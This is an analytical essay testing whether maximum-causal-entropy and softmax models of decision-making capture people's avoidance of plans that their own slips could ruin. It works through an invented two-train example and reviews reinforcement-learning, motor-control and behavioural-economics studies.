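The softmax column shows a problem with the quantal response model. As the loss from a mistake grows, the chance of making it falls exponentially, so the expected harm soon shrinks towards zero. The agent will therefore avoid a route where several minor mistakes are possible but accept one along a deadly ledge, because it is almost certain not to fall and the model does not count the effort of being careful. People who keep away from ledges must either slip more often than the softmax predicts or find it an effort to be so careful. A KL penalty counts this effort, but only up to a fixed limit.

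As losses grow, slips also become rarer much more slowly in Van Damme and Weibull's model than in Myerson's. When δ is very small, a slip that loses 100 is still about a tenth as likely as one that loses 10, whereas Myerson's proper equilibrium requires that ratio to shrink towards zero. So how strongly a person should avoid a fragile plan depends on how quickly their mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and on how much effort it takes to make them rarer.

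## Does maximising entropy avoid mistake-sensitive strategies? The train example computed

The third step of the argument is that entropy regularisation favours strategies that stay good when actions vary. We can check this by computing the model's prediction for the two trains. Skalse and Abate give no numbers for their example, so the ones here are invented. The direct train takes 60 minutes. The other route takes 50 minutes if the traveller catches the second train and 90 if they miss it. Every train runs on time, so the traveller misses it only by making a mistake, such as walking to the wrong platform. Each minute has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and α is 10 minutes.

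### Adding up the journeys

Gleave and Toyer show that when every action has only one possible outcome, the MCE policy reduces to the rule that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008, which gives each complete journey a probability proportional to its weight, exp(total reward/α). So we can list the journeys and compare their weights, setting the weight of a successful connection to 1.

| Journey | Minutes | Relative weight |
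|---|---|---|
| Change trains and catch the second | 50 | 1 |
| Change trains and miss the second | 90 | e⁻⁴ = 0.018 |
| Direct train | 60 | e⁻¹ = 0.368 |

A Boltzmann-rational traveller assumes they will catch the second train, so the risk of missing it does not affect their choice. They take the connecting route with probability 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731.

An MCE traveller counts both journeys that begin with the connecting route, so the probability of choosing that route is 1.018/(1.018 + 0.368) = 0.735. The chance of a mistake makes this risky route slightly more attractive, but the argument holds only if it makes the route less attractive.

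The soft value shows why. At the change, the traveller misses the second train 1.8% of the time. This lengthens the average journey from 50 to 50.7 minutes, but the entropy of the choice is worth 0.9 minutes, so the soft value of the connecting route is −49.8 instead of −50. Whatever the numbers, the soft value of a choice is never lower than the value of its best option, so adding a way to go wrong can only raise it. So the entropy bonus can favour the direct train only if that route offers choices too.

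### What there is to do on the direct train

Suppose a passenger on the direct train can read or look out of the window, and neither affects the arrival time. The model now counts two direct journeys, each with a weight of 0.368. The soft value of the direct train rises by α log 2, from −60 to −53.1, and the probability of the connecting route falls to 1.018/(1.018 + 0.736) = 0.58.

If the connecting route has two changes and the direct route has two such harmless decisions, there are four direct journeys, with a total weight of 1.47. If each missed change adds 40 minutes, the weights of the connecting journeys add up to 1.018², or 1.04. The probability of taking the connecting route is now 0.41, so the traveller takes the direct train more often than not, as Skalse and Abate suggest.

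But we could equally suppose that the traveller chooses between a window seat and an aisle seat each time they board a train. The connecting route then has two harmless choices and the direct train has one. The weights become 4.07 for the connecting route and 0.74 for the direct train, so the probability of taking the connecting route rises to 0.85. The table gives this probability for each description of the options, and includes the KL penalty with a uniform reference policy for comparison.

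| What the traveller decides | Boltzmann | MCE | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change; nothing on the direct train | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| One change; one harmless choice on the direct train | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Two changes; two harmless choices on the direct train | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| One change; a choice of two seats on every train | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| One change with three platforms, one of them right; nothing on the direct train | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

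So the MCE policy avoids the fragile route under some descriptions of the options and favours it under others, although the trains and timetable are the same. The KL penalty does better because harmless choices add nothing to a route's value. Only the choice at the change of trains matters, because catching the right train takes precision.

Skalse and Abate's definitions help their case here, because every state has the same set of actions and every trajectory goes on for ever. A passenger on the direct train, or one who has already arrived, therefore has as many actions as one who is changing trains, and the plain bonus gives the same policy as the KL penalty. Models that researchers fit to data don't always meet these conditions. In Ziebart and colleagues' road network, for example, the available turns depend on the junction and the costs stop at the destination.

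Even with the KL penalty, the probability of choosing the connecting route depends on how many wrong platforms there are. It is 0.58 with one, 0.48 with two and 0.24 with nine. Anyone who builds such a model has to decide whether to count "the wrong platform" as one action or nine, because the story about the two trains can be modelled either way.

*Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) describes the general problem. In its simplest example, an agent can go straight to its destination or pass through a state with n equivalent ways onward. Every path has the same reward, yet the agent goes straight only 1/(n + 1) of the time. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a related point about actions that lead to the same place, such as boarding a train by its front or rear door. Maximising the entropy of actions biases the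 agent towards that place, because each door counts as a separate action.

Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the temperature in each state by the logarithm of the number of actions available there. In the train example, the number of harmless options would then no longer affect the result, but having a choice among them still would. If the passenger on the direct train had two things to do instead of one, the probability of taking the connecting route would fall from 0.68 to 0.52. It would also be 0.52 if they had ten.

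Ziebart and colleagues saw it as an advantage that equally good journeys are equally probable, because the probability of a route then doesn't depend on where it branches off from the others. This is reasonable for different routes through Pittsburgh, but harder to defend for journeys that differ only in whether the passenger read a book.

### A mistake ten times as costly

Suppose the connecting train is the last of the evening, so missing it adds 400 minutes instead of 40. We would expect a cautious person to be much keener on the direct train. But with one harmless choice on the direct train, the MCE probability of the connecting route falls only from 0.581 to 0.576.

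The table compares this with two models from the previous section that have no entropy bonus. In one, the traveller slips according to the softmax, and in the other, the traveller misses the change 5% of the time and picks the route with the shorter average time.

| Minutes lost by missing the change | MCE: probability of connecting route | Softmax slips, no bonus: probability of connecting route | Fixed 5% chance of a slip |
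|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.68 | Connecting route (average 50.5 minutes) |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.72 | Connecting route (average 52 minutes) |
| 400 | 0.58 | 0.73 | Direct train (connecting route would average 70) |

If the traveller has a fixed 5% chance of missing the connection by mistake, the connecting route takes an average of 50 minutes plus 5% of the delay this causes, so the traveller switches to the direct train once that delay exceeds 200 minutes.

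For the MCE traveller, a larger loss reduces the weight of the missed connection, but that weight can't fall below zero. If missing the change lost no time, the soft value of the connecting route would be −50 + α log 2, or −43.1. If the loss were infinite, the soft value would be −50. A more severe mistake can therefore lower the soft value by at most 6.9 minutes, and the first 40 minutes of loss account for nearly all of that. Because the connecting route is ten minutes faster, it remains the more likely choice however bad the wrong platform is, when the direct train has one harmless choice. The KL penalty also limits the effect of the mistake's severity to 6.9 minutes.

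With softmax slips and no bonus, very costly mistakes do little expected harm because they become so rare, as on the deadly ledge. If missing the change loses L minutes, the expected harm is

L / (1 + exp(L/α))

which peaks at about 0.28α, or 2.8 minutes, when a missed connection costs 12.8 minutes. Beyond that point, a worse mistake makes the traveller more willing to take the connecting route.

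If α is 10 minutes and missing a connection loses a commuter 400 minutes, the predicted chance of missing it is about four in a billion billion, which is far lower than any real commuter's.

### Why a longer journey can look better

Passengers make more than one harmless choice in an hour. If the passenger on the direct train chooses every minute between reading and looking out of the window, each minute adds a bonus of 6.9 and subtracts only 1, so the journey has a soft value of 60 × 5.93, or about +356. The MCE traveller now gains from being on the train, and a two-hour direct train would be worth +712.

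For the connecting route, suppose that the change takes up one of the 50 minutes, that the other 49 offer the same harmless choice, and that there is nothing to choose during the extra wait after a missed change. The route is then worth about +290, so the traveller takes the direct train 99.9% of the time. Of the difference of 66 between the two routes, about 59 comes from the direct train taking ten minutes longer and only 7 from the need for care at the change, so this preference does not strongly support the argument.

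The problem gets worse if the traveller also has a choice every minute while waiting after a missed change. Missing the second train is then worth about +527, far more than catching it or taking the direct train, so the MCE traveller would take the connecting route in order to miss the connection.

Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, found this behaviour in learning algorithms and called it "reward inflation". The bonus stops when the task ends, so the agent has an incentive not to finish. In one test, an agent had to walk along a chain of five positions, losing 0.05 at every step before the last one. Acting at random earned it an entropy bonus of about 0.14 per step. When the weight on entropy was fixed, the agent made hardly any progress along the chain. In another test, a simulated two-legged robot did the splits and stayed in place, which prolonged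 the episode.

Waiting can even make the soft value infinite. Suppose that a traveller on a platform can board a train or wait another minute, again with α at 10 and a reward of −1 for each action. Under a formula from Mohammadpour and colleagues, a traveller with one way to pass the time boards with probability 9.5% each minute. With two ways to pass the time, the sum over all possible journeys diverges, because each extra minute doubles the number of journeys but reduces each one's weight by only about a tenth. Ziebart and colleagues noted in 2008 that this can happen even if every reward is negative. They added that it can't happen to a model fitted to trips that end, because fitting makes the rewards negative enough to prevent it.

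Several changes would prevent these results. Under the KL penalty, an extra minute on the train is just a minute lost. A temperature below 1.44 minutes would also work, because the bonus for a choice between two options would then be worth less than a minute. If the traveller goes on choosing for ever after arriving, as in Skalse and Abate's setup, finishing early doesn't forfeit any bonus. Yu and colleagues found that the standard algorithm learned the best behaviour in a version of the chain task that never ended.

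They also tried removing the entropy bonus from the agent's estimates of future value while still using it to keep each choice random, which is essentially the quantal response rule. This version matched or beat the full one in both performance and robustness across a large set of control tasks. These tests give little reason to think that robustness depends on counting future entropy.

### When only a precise action will do

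The most direct test of the third step comes from Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. They study agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles, and begin with a toy problem much like the choice between the two trains.

The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state the agent picks again, earning 1 if the number is between −0.1 and 0.1 and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it picks. An optimal agent always goes to the good state and then picks a number between −0.1 and 0.1.

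For an MCE agent with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, an integral replaces the sum in the soft value. The values of going to each state are

good state: 0.99 × log(0.2 e¹ + 1.8 e⁻²⁰) = −0.603

bad state: 0.99 × log(2 e⁻¹) = −0.304

where 0.2 and 1.8 are the widths of the ranges that succeed and fail. The agent therefore goes to the good state only 43% of the time. Both states offer the same range of actions, so the plain bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy give the same answer, and the harmless options can't be responsible for it. Under the KL penalty, keeping to a tenth of the range costs log 10, or 2.3, which is more than the 2 that the agent gains by succeeding.

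This supports the third step, since the agent tends to avoid a state where most actions would be disastrous. However, it avoids that state because the band is narrow, not because it expects a disaster. Once in the good state, it would pick a number outside the band only about seven times in a billion, so by staying away it gives up a reward it would almost certainly receive. The severity of the failure hardly matters, since the agent would still choose the good state 43% of the time if failing lost 5 or 1,000 instead of 20.

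Zhang and colleagues also trained agents on the toy problem with two popular algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus entropy, did worse than the exact MCE policy and sent almost every attempt to the bad state. This was partly because SAC describes the agent's choices with a single bell curve, which it centred in the wrong half of the range. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

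They then prove that such problems can be built into any task with continuous actions. Take a state s and insert a new state between it and each state that can follow. At the new state, some actions lead on to the original destination, with value Q₁, and the others lead to a dead end, with value Q₂. If these ranges of actions have widths w₁ and w₂, the soft value of the new state is

α log( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

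An optimal agent considers only the better of Q₁ and Q₂, so the widths don't affect it. But changing the widths and the reward at the dead end can give the new state any soft value. According to the theorem, we can therefore make the MCE policy at s follow any pattern without changing the optimal policy. Repeating this at every state produces a task where the MCE policy earns as little as the worst policy in the original task. The harmless choices on the direct train are a small example, because they change the MCE probability without changing which route is fastest. The theorem proves only that these tasks exist, not how often they arise in practice.

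Zhang and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on simulated machines, using five random seeds for each task. SAC did worse than PPO at keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, making a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) follow a path, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC learned quickly with a simplified model of the quadrotor, but it always failed with a realistic one, where it had to set all four rotor speeds separately.

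In the vehicle task, the SAC agent went wrong at a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track and only a small range of steering and braking actions would have brought it back. The SAC agent steered further off course, while the PPO agent braked and turned back towards the track. Zhang and colleagues used the SAC agent's experience to train a second set of value estimates without the entropy bonus, and these estimates identified the right range of actions.

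These algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so comparing them can't show that entropy caused the failures. In a more convincing experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed SAC to use the estimates without entropy whenever they differed greatly from the soft values. The modified agent steered the vehicle back onto the track and lifted the quadrotor to its path.

In the train example, the route that demands less precision is also the one where less can go wrong. For the vehicle, however, the states that demand little precision include those where it has already left the track, because every action there is about equally bad. The entropy bonus draws an agent towards states where its choices make little difference, whether things are going well or have already gone wrong. A driver who expects to make mistakes has good reason to slow down before a bend, but no reason to prefer being off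 the track, so the argument about bounded rationality requires an agent that prefers such states only when things are going well.

The bonus does not always make an agent more cautious either. SAC did better than PPO in three other tasks. In one, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, it did better by leaning forward. Zhang and colleagues call this a risky move, and at that stage of training the estimates without entropy were higher for a more stable pose, but the lean led to better hopping later. In another task, PPO got stuck in front of a wall, while SAC found a way round it.

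Other engineers have tried to keep the benefits of randomness without losing precision where it matters. In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to algorithms that aim for the same entropy in every state, and instead set an entropy budget for the whole trajectory. They gave a much smaller budget to two simulated robots that tended to fall over when they acted too randomly, and both scored higher than under the standard method.

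*FastDSAC* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) redistributes randomness among a humanoid robot's joints. The agent learns a weight for each joint, and the weights must average 1, so more randomness in one joint means less in another. It can then move almost without randomness where precision matters and vary its movements elsewhere. On two difficult tasks, involving basketball and balancing, its final scores were 1.8 and 3.5 times those of a leading method that has no entropy bonus. An agent that maximises entropy can therefore avoid the failures that Zhang and colleagues found. But this agent succeeds by carrying out the demanding task precisely, not by avoiding it as the traveller does in Skalse and Abate's example.

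## Do people avoid strategies that their own mistakes would ruin?

The second step of the argument is that people who make mistakes tend to avoid strategies that mistakes would ruin. To support it, a study has to find people giving something up because they expect to go wrong themselves. A commuter who takes the direct train every day may be afraid of boarding the wrong train when changing, but may also dislike stairs, cold platforms or late trains, and only the first reason is relevant to this step.

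### Passengers who avoid changing trains

Transport researchers measure how much passengers dislike changing trains by comparing the routes they take with those they could have taken. In the simplest version, each route has a score

score = −(b × minutes of travel + c × number of changes)

and the researchers look for the values of b and c that best explain the choices. The ratio c/b is the transfer penalty, the number of extra minutes passengers will travel to avoid one change. Wilson and Attanucci (2008), in a lecture at MIT, list estimates that Alger and colleagues made in Stockholm in 1971. The penalty was 4.4 minutes for changing between underground trains and 14.8 minutes for changing between other trains. The model counted the walk to the stop and the initial wait separately.

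In the invented example of the two trains, the connecting route is ten minutes faster if nothing goes wrong. A passenger with a penalty of 14.8 minutes would take the direct train, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but one with a penalty of 4.4 minutes would take the connecting route.

A rough calculation suggests that fear of mistakes explains little of this. Suppose a passenger who boards the wrong underground train loses 15 minutes. A passenger who cares only about average journey time would need to make this mistake at 29% of changes to justify a penalty of 4.4 minutes. On the main line, if a mistake causes a missed connection and loses an hour, a penalty of 14.8 minutes requires a mistake at one change in four. Regular passengers probably make mistakes far less often. At a rate of 2%, mistakes would account for 0.3 minutes of the first penalty and 1.2 minutes of the second. Passengers may,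 however, overestimate how often they make mistakes, or dread them out of proportion to the time they lose.

We would expect the higher penalty for main-line trains if people feared missing a connection through their own fault, because they would wait longer for the next train. But the longer gap between trains also makes a late train more disruptive and an ordinary wait longer.

Guo and Wilson (2011), in *Assessing the cost of transfer inconvenience in public transport systems*, estimated transfer penalties for individual stations on the London Underground. They combined surveys of the routes passengers took between 1998 and 2005 with journey times from a model of the network, and allowed for the number of escalators and changes of level at each station. Some of the penalty therefore reflects effort. Station layout does not separate effort from error very well, though, since a long series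 of corridors is both tiring to walk and easy to get lost in. Comparing regular passengers with newcomers at the same station would help, because both groups face the same stairs and trains but the regulars know the way.

### Aiming near a penalty

Experiments on movement match the premise much more closely. When someone reaches quickly for a small target, their finger lands slightly off, in a different place each time. These errors are slips in the ordinary sense, because the person knows exactly where they want to touch.

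In the early 2000s Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy used this scatter to test whether people allow for their own errors. People earned points for touching a target circle on a screen and lost points for touching a penalty circle that partly overlapped it. The experimenters measured each person's scatter, calculated the aim point that would earn that person the most on average, and compared it with where they aimed. The two matched closely, as the review *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* describes. Jarbo, Flemming and Verstynen (2018) summarise a series of such studies, in which people aimed further from the penalty when it was larger or when their movements varied more.

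To find the best aim point m for someone whose endpoints have a standard deviation of σ, we average the payoff f(x) over the places where the movement might end:

G(m) = ∫ f(x) N(x | m, σ²) dx

Here N is the bell curve centred on m. For example, suppose a movement earns 100 points if it stops exactly at an edge, one point less for every millimetre it stops short, and nothing if it goes over. A person with a scatter of 10 mm should aim 17 mm short of the edge and will go over 5% of the time. With a scatter of 20 mm, they should aim 25 mm short and will go over 10% of the time. Both people want to stop at the edge, and how far short each should aim depends only on their scatter.

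Hudson and colleagues (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, altered the uncertainty of people's movements during the experiment. People shifted their aim away from the penalty roughly as the calculation requires, wherever the penalty was on the screen.

This is good evidence for the premise, but simple learning could also explain it. A person who has just lost points may be more cautious on the next attempt without having any idea of how variable their movements are. This matters little for the argument about trains, which allows for several ways of becoming cautious, including avoiding fragile plans because they have gone badly before. The SARSA algorithm avoids the cliff in the same way.

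### When people aim too close

In later experiments, people were much worse at allowing for their own errors when the payoff dropped suddenly past a certain point. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, asked 15 people to press a button as close as possible to 2.3 seconds after a signal. They earned up to 100 points for being close but nothing if they were late. The best plan was to aim early by an amount that depended on their own timing errors.

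Each person had 2,250 attempts over nine days and saw the score every time. Their timing became more consistent over the first few days and then stopped improving. Their choice of when to aim for improved less. On the ninth day, ten of the 15 were still aiming significantly too late or too early for their own level of accuracy, and people who had taken too much risk on the first day generally still did on the last. One participant aimed close to the deadline throughout, however variable their responses were. When being late was no worse than being early, the same people aimed correctly.

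Their errors went in both directions. By Ota and colleagues' fitted measure of risk attitude, 11 of the 15 were risk-seeking on the first day and seven on the last. Ota and colleagues also review earlier work with similar results. O'Brien and Ahmed found that most people took too much risk near a cliff in the payoffs, whether they reached with an arm or moved their whole body. Wu and colleagues found that people aimed well when the best aim point lay inside the target, but badly when it lay inside the penalty region.

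One reason for the lack of progress may be that these mistakes lose few points. In the example with the edge, someone with a scatter of 20 mm who aims 17 mm short, as if their scatter were only 10 mm, scores an average of 61 points instead of 63. Random variation in the scores would easily hide that difference. But showing people their errors directly does not seem to solve the problem. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, a follow-up on reaching movements, one group saw a display of their own scatter, and it had little effect on how much risk they took. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* had more success by having people compete.

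In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, the most recent of these experiments, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) asked 120 psychology students to look quickly at a horizontal bar. One half of the bar carried a reward and the other half a penalty twice as large. Both increased towards the centre, so the largest reward was right beside the largest penalty. The students received accurate feedback for the first 300 trials. For the next 300, the experimenters added random errors to the feedback to make the students' eye movements look less accurate than they were.

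The students responded by aiming further from the penalty, as the premise predicts. Their average endpoint moved from 0.84 to 0.93 degrees from the centre of the bar. Compensating fully for the apparent loss of accuracy required a shift of about 0.24 to 0.28 degrees, so they made roughly a third of the adjustment, though Wolf and colleagues put it at about a quarter. The students had been told that a new algorithm was calculating where they looked, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that they may have blamed it for some of the errors. If so, the small response is weaker evidence of how people treat mistakes they accept as their own. Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice could also have affected the results.

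Some people stayed well clear of the penalty, while others strayed into it repeatedly. The group that saw its score after every movement earned the most, and it erred mainly by taking too much risk. With accurate feedback, 47% of its trials landed closer to the penalty than was optimal and 23% landed too far away.

So people take their own variability into account, but imperfectly, and many stay too close to the edge when a small error would have very bad consequences. According to the argument about trains, this is when people should be most cautious. Aiming a little to the left also differs in kind from choosing another route, because someone who adjusts their aim is still carrying out the same plan, whereas the traveller gives up the faster plan altogether.

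Choosing where to walk is a better parallel, because a person can reject a risky route before taking a step. The review of falls in ageing reports that people move more cautiously at height, but results were mixed when experimenters let older adults choose between a risky plank and a safe one. Older adults have more reason than most people to expect a stumble, so a strong tendency to avoid plans that a mistake would ruin should be easy to find in this group.

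### Choosing the simple option

In many decisions, the mistakes people risk making are errors of reasoning. In *Complexity and Sophistication*, Carvalho and Silverman (2024) gave people investment problems and randomly varied their complexity. They also offered some participants a simple alternative to choosing a portfolio. Carvalho and Silverman call people sophisticated if they know when they are better off opting out.

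When the problems were complex, less skilled participants opted out even where the simple alternative was dominated, meaning that the investment problem contained a better option, and they earned lower returns. On the face of it, this is the behaviour in Skalse and Abate's example, since people who are more likely to make mistakes gave up a better plan for a simpler one. The experimenters assigned complexity at random, so we can be confident that it caused the change.

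It is less clear why people opt out of complex problems. Opting out saves effort, and the less skilled save the most. Someone who was sure of finding the right answer after an hour's work might still decide that it wasn't worth the time. If people opted out because they expected to choose badly, the lower returns suggest that they were too pessimistic about their ability. Participants in Liu and Gershman's experiment erred the other way when they did worse than they would have by always pressing the safety key. Neither group seems to have judged very accurately how error-prone it was.

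A dislike of complexity can make people cautious even if they never make mistakes. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, describe a person who worries that their model of the world is wrong and so judges each option by a pessimistic account of what might happen. The person also prefers pessimistic accounts that are simple, meaning those with low entropy. It is easy to construct a simple account in which a risky option goes badly, so this preference tends to favour the safe option.

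Suppose a risky option pays 1 with 70% probability and nothing otherwise, while a safe option always pays 0.55. With the weight on misspecification set to 1, as in the paper's illustration, and no preference for simplicity, the risky option has a value of 0.58, slightly above the safe option's 0.55. With a strong preference for simplicity (a weight of 0.95), the safe option has the higher value, at 1.21 compared with 1.20.

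This assumes that the safe option has two equally likely outcomes that happen to be worth the same. If one outcome were nearly certain, the option's value would stay close to 0.55, and the preference for simplicity would favour the risky option instead. The harmless choices on the direct train caused a similar problem for the MCE policy. Still, the model is a reminder that people can choose the safe option because they distrust their information, without considering their own mistakes.

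### A tower of cups

Roboticists have directly tested a softmax model of human behaviour on a choice between a safe plan and a fragile one. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), people worked with a robot arm to stack five cups. They could build a stable tower that earned 20 points and never fell, or an unstable one that earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time.

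The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so building it was the best choice by one point. Fifty people answered an online version after watching five videos of each tower, and they overwhelmingly chose the stable one. Ten more people built towers in the laboratory after ten practice rounds, and they chose the stable tower in 75% of trials.

Kwon and colleagues compared two models of these choices. The first, the "noisily rational" model, is a softmax over average rewards. The MCE policy reduces to the same softmax when a person makes a single choice and chance determines the outcome. This model can never give the stable tower a probability above 50%, because that tower has the lower average reward. The second model was prospect theory, from behavioural economics, in which people distort both payoffs and probabilities. Prospect theory fitted the choices far better. The robot that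 used it also got in people's way less often, and they finished their towers sooner.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the risk-aware model has several extra parameters and Kwon and colleagues measured its fit on the same choices they had used to set them. A model that flexible can match almost any split between two options. A very slight aversion to risk is also enough to produce the result. If people value x points at x to the power 0.97, the two towers are about equally attractive, and with any lower power the stable one is more attractive.

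The larger problem for the argument about trains is that participants' mistakes did not cause the collapses. The tower fell with a fixed probability however carefully they worked, and they learned that probability from videos or practice. Someone who chose the stable tower was avoiding a bad lottery, as a passenger avoids an unreliable train, and could have done so without doubting their own skill.

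Kwon and colleagues ran a driving study with the same limitation. Thirty people imagined approaching a yellow light on their way to return a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, and stopping would make them late and incur a fine. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. They did this both when they had eight seconds to decide and when they had unlimited time. This counts slightly against explaining their caution by limited thinking time, although everyone answered the timed questions first, which may have influenced their untimed answers.

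### Relying on someone else

People also give up money to avoid depending on another person's rationality. Beard and Beil (1994), in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, studied a game in which one player moves first and a second player, who sees that move, may then decide the outcome. The first player does best by trusting the second to choose whatever pays the second most.

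Suppose the first player can take $9 for certain or pass the decision to the second player. Passing earns the first player $10 if the second player maximises their own payoff and $3 if not, so it is better on average as long as the second player fails to maximise less than one time in seven. Beard and Beil ran several versions of such a game. First players were often unwilling to rely on the second player, although nearly all the second players who got the chance did maximise.

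People clearly avoided a plan here that one wrong action would ruin, and they avoided it more than the actual rate of wrong actions justified. But the wrong action would have been the second mover's, not their own. First movers might also have had reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as suspecting the second mover of spite or resenting leaving the second mover with more money.

People may not distrust themselves as much as they distrust others, since most of us know our own intentions and feel in control of what we do. Beard and Beil's results would look the same if people ignored their own later mistakes, as players do in van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium.

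### Varying only the cost of a slip

None of these studies changes only the consequences of a person's own slip, but two experiments on movement come close. *Learning from the value of your mistakes* added a cliff-like region to one side of a reaching task, which changed the consequences of an error without changing its size. People then corrected errors away from the cliff less, so they were taking those consequences into account. In *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, people chose between risky lotteries using arm movements in one task and whole-body leaning in another. They did each task both at ground level and on a raised platform, where a fall would be worse. In both experiments, however, people could move more carefully when more was at stake, which changes the chance of a slip and the effort of avoiding one.

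A simple experiment could prevent that. Participants choose between a safe route worth 60 points and a demanding one worth 70. On the demanding route, they see one of four symbols and have half a second to press the matching key. They know the rule well, so a wrong key is a slip, and it loses them x points. Before they start, they choose a route for each of many possible values of x. The computer then picks one value but reveals it only after they have pressed the key, so they cannot take extra care when x is large. The number of keys is always four.

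A person who slips 4% of the time and cares only about the average should switch to the safe route when x exceeds 250, while one who slips 10% of the time should switch at 100. Under the MCE policy, by contrast, the preference between the routes hardly changes once the loss from a slip is several times α.

The same participants should also face a version in which they still press the key, but a computer makes them fail with a probability equal to their own slip rate in practice. This keeps the effort and the odds the same as in the original task. If people switch to the safe route at the same value of x in both versions, they treat their own slips like any other risk. If they switch much later when the slips are their own, they are cautious about chance but trust themselves too much. The premise then fails for them, even if they always take the direct train.

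## Do human errors have the form the model predicts?

A traveller could avoid fragile plans and still make mistakes quite unlike those of an MCE agent. The model has a precise rule for how often each action occurs:

log[ π(a|s) / π(b|s) ] = [ Q_soft(s,a) − Q_soft(s,b) ] / α

Errors therefore become exponentially rarer as the loss from them grows, and nothing else about the actions matters. The odds of choosing one action over another don't depend on the other options or on what the person did yesterday, and α is the same for easy and hard choices. There is good evidence that errors with larger losses are rarer, but the evidence for the model's other predictions is much weaker.

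### Costly mistakes are rarer

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 50 students play a game in pairs. Each student named an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both received the lower of the two amounts, and whoever named the higher one also paid the other a penalty. Perfectly rational players would both name 180, whatever the penalty, because each could gain by slightly undercutting any higher amount the other named. When the penalty was 180 cents, nearly 80% of the students chose the minimum, and the average was 201. When it was 5 cents, about as many chose the maximum, and the average was 280.

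The cost of a mistake explains the difference. If the other student names 200, the best reply is 199. Naming 300 instead earns 9 cents less when the penalty is 5, and 359 cents less when it is 180. When mistakes cost little, high amounts also become more common because a student who expects others to name them has a reason to go higher too. In an earlier experiment with repeated play and amounts from 80 to 200 cents, the average in the final rounds was 195 with a penalty of 5 and 81 with a penalty of 80. A quantal response equilibrium with softmax errors came close to predicting the distribution of the later amounts.

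Goeree and Holt also tested a version of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they don't. In standard theory, a player's probabilities depend only on the opponent's payoffs, so changing a player's own payoff should not affect that player's choices. Goeree and Holt changed what the first player could win by choosing "Top". When the prize was 80 cents, 48% chose it. At 320 cents 96% did, and at 44 cents 8% did. Any model in which people choose better-paid actions more often predicts changes in these directions.

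The taxi study gives similar support for whole journeys. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 7,403 trips across a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The route with the shortest expected travel time matched 72.4% of the distance driven, so most of the improvement came from learning the drivers' preferences and not from the MCE model's small lead over the Boltzmann-rational one. The two models differed more in the probability they gave the route a driver actually took, which was on average nearly three times as high under the MCE model.

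However, Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of preferences to all 25 drivers. If each driver always took their own favourite route, the combined data would still look random.

A good fit supports a model only if the model could have fitted badly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium in its general form can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game. For example, suppose someone chooses an option worth 0 over one worth 10 nine times out of ten. The model fits these choices perfectly if we assume a random error that adds 20 to the value of the worse option nine times in ten and subtracts 180 the rest of the time, so that it averages zero.

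Goeree, Holt and Palfrey responded by requiring the model to predict that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. The softmax meets this requirement and has only one free parameter, so data can contradict it. Adding parameters to improve its fit makes it harder to refute.

### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known objection to the softmax concerns options that resemble each other. The economist Gerard Debreu raised it in 1960, and economists now usually illustrate it with buses. A commuter thinks driving and taking the red bus are equally good, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If the commuter counts red and blue buses as separate options, the softmax assigns a probability of one third to all three options, so repainting alone cuts driving from 50% to 33%. With buses in ten colours, the commuter would drive only 9% of the time.

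Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the odds of driving against taking the red bus must stay even after the painting, because they were even before it. A real commuter would presumably keep driving half the time and take whichever bus came first on the other days.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with routes instead of buses. People online chose a path to a goal on a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group could go round the left or the right side by equally long paths, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had two additional paths on the right, of the same length as the first. A softmax over whole paths, which is the MCE policy in this setting, predicts that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

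The LESS model that Bobu and colleagues propose divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

p(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity to all paths)

Three nearly identical paths on the right then count as roughly one, and the model predicts 47.5% for the left. The observed figure is consistent with this prediction but not with 23%. But with so few people, the true figure could be between about 25% and 57%, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the softmax than for LESS. People also favoured one of the three paths on the right, which neither model predicts.

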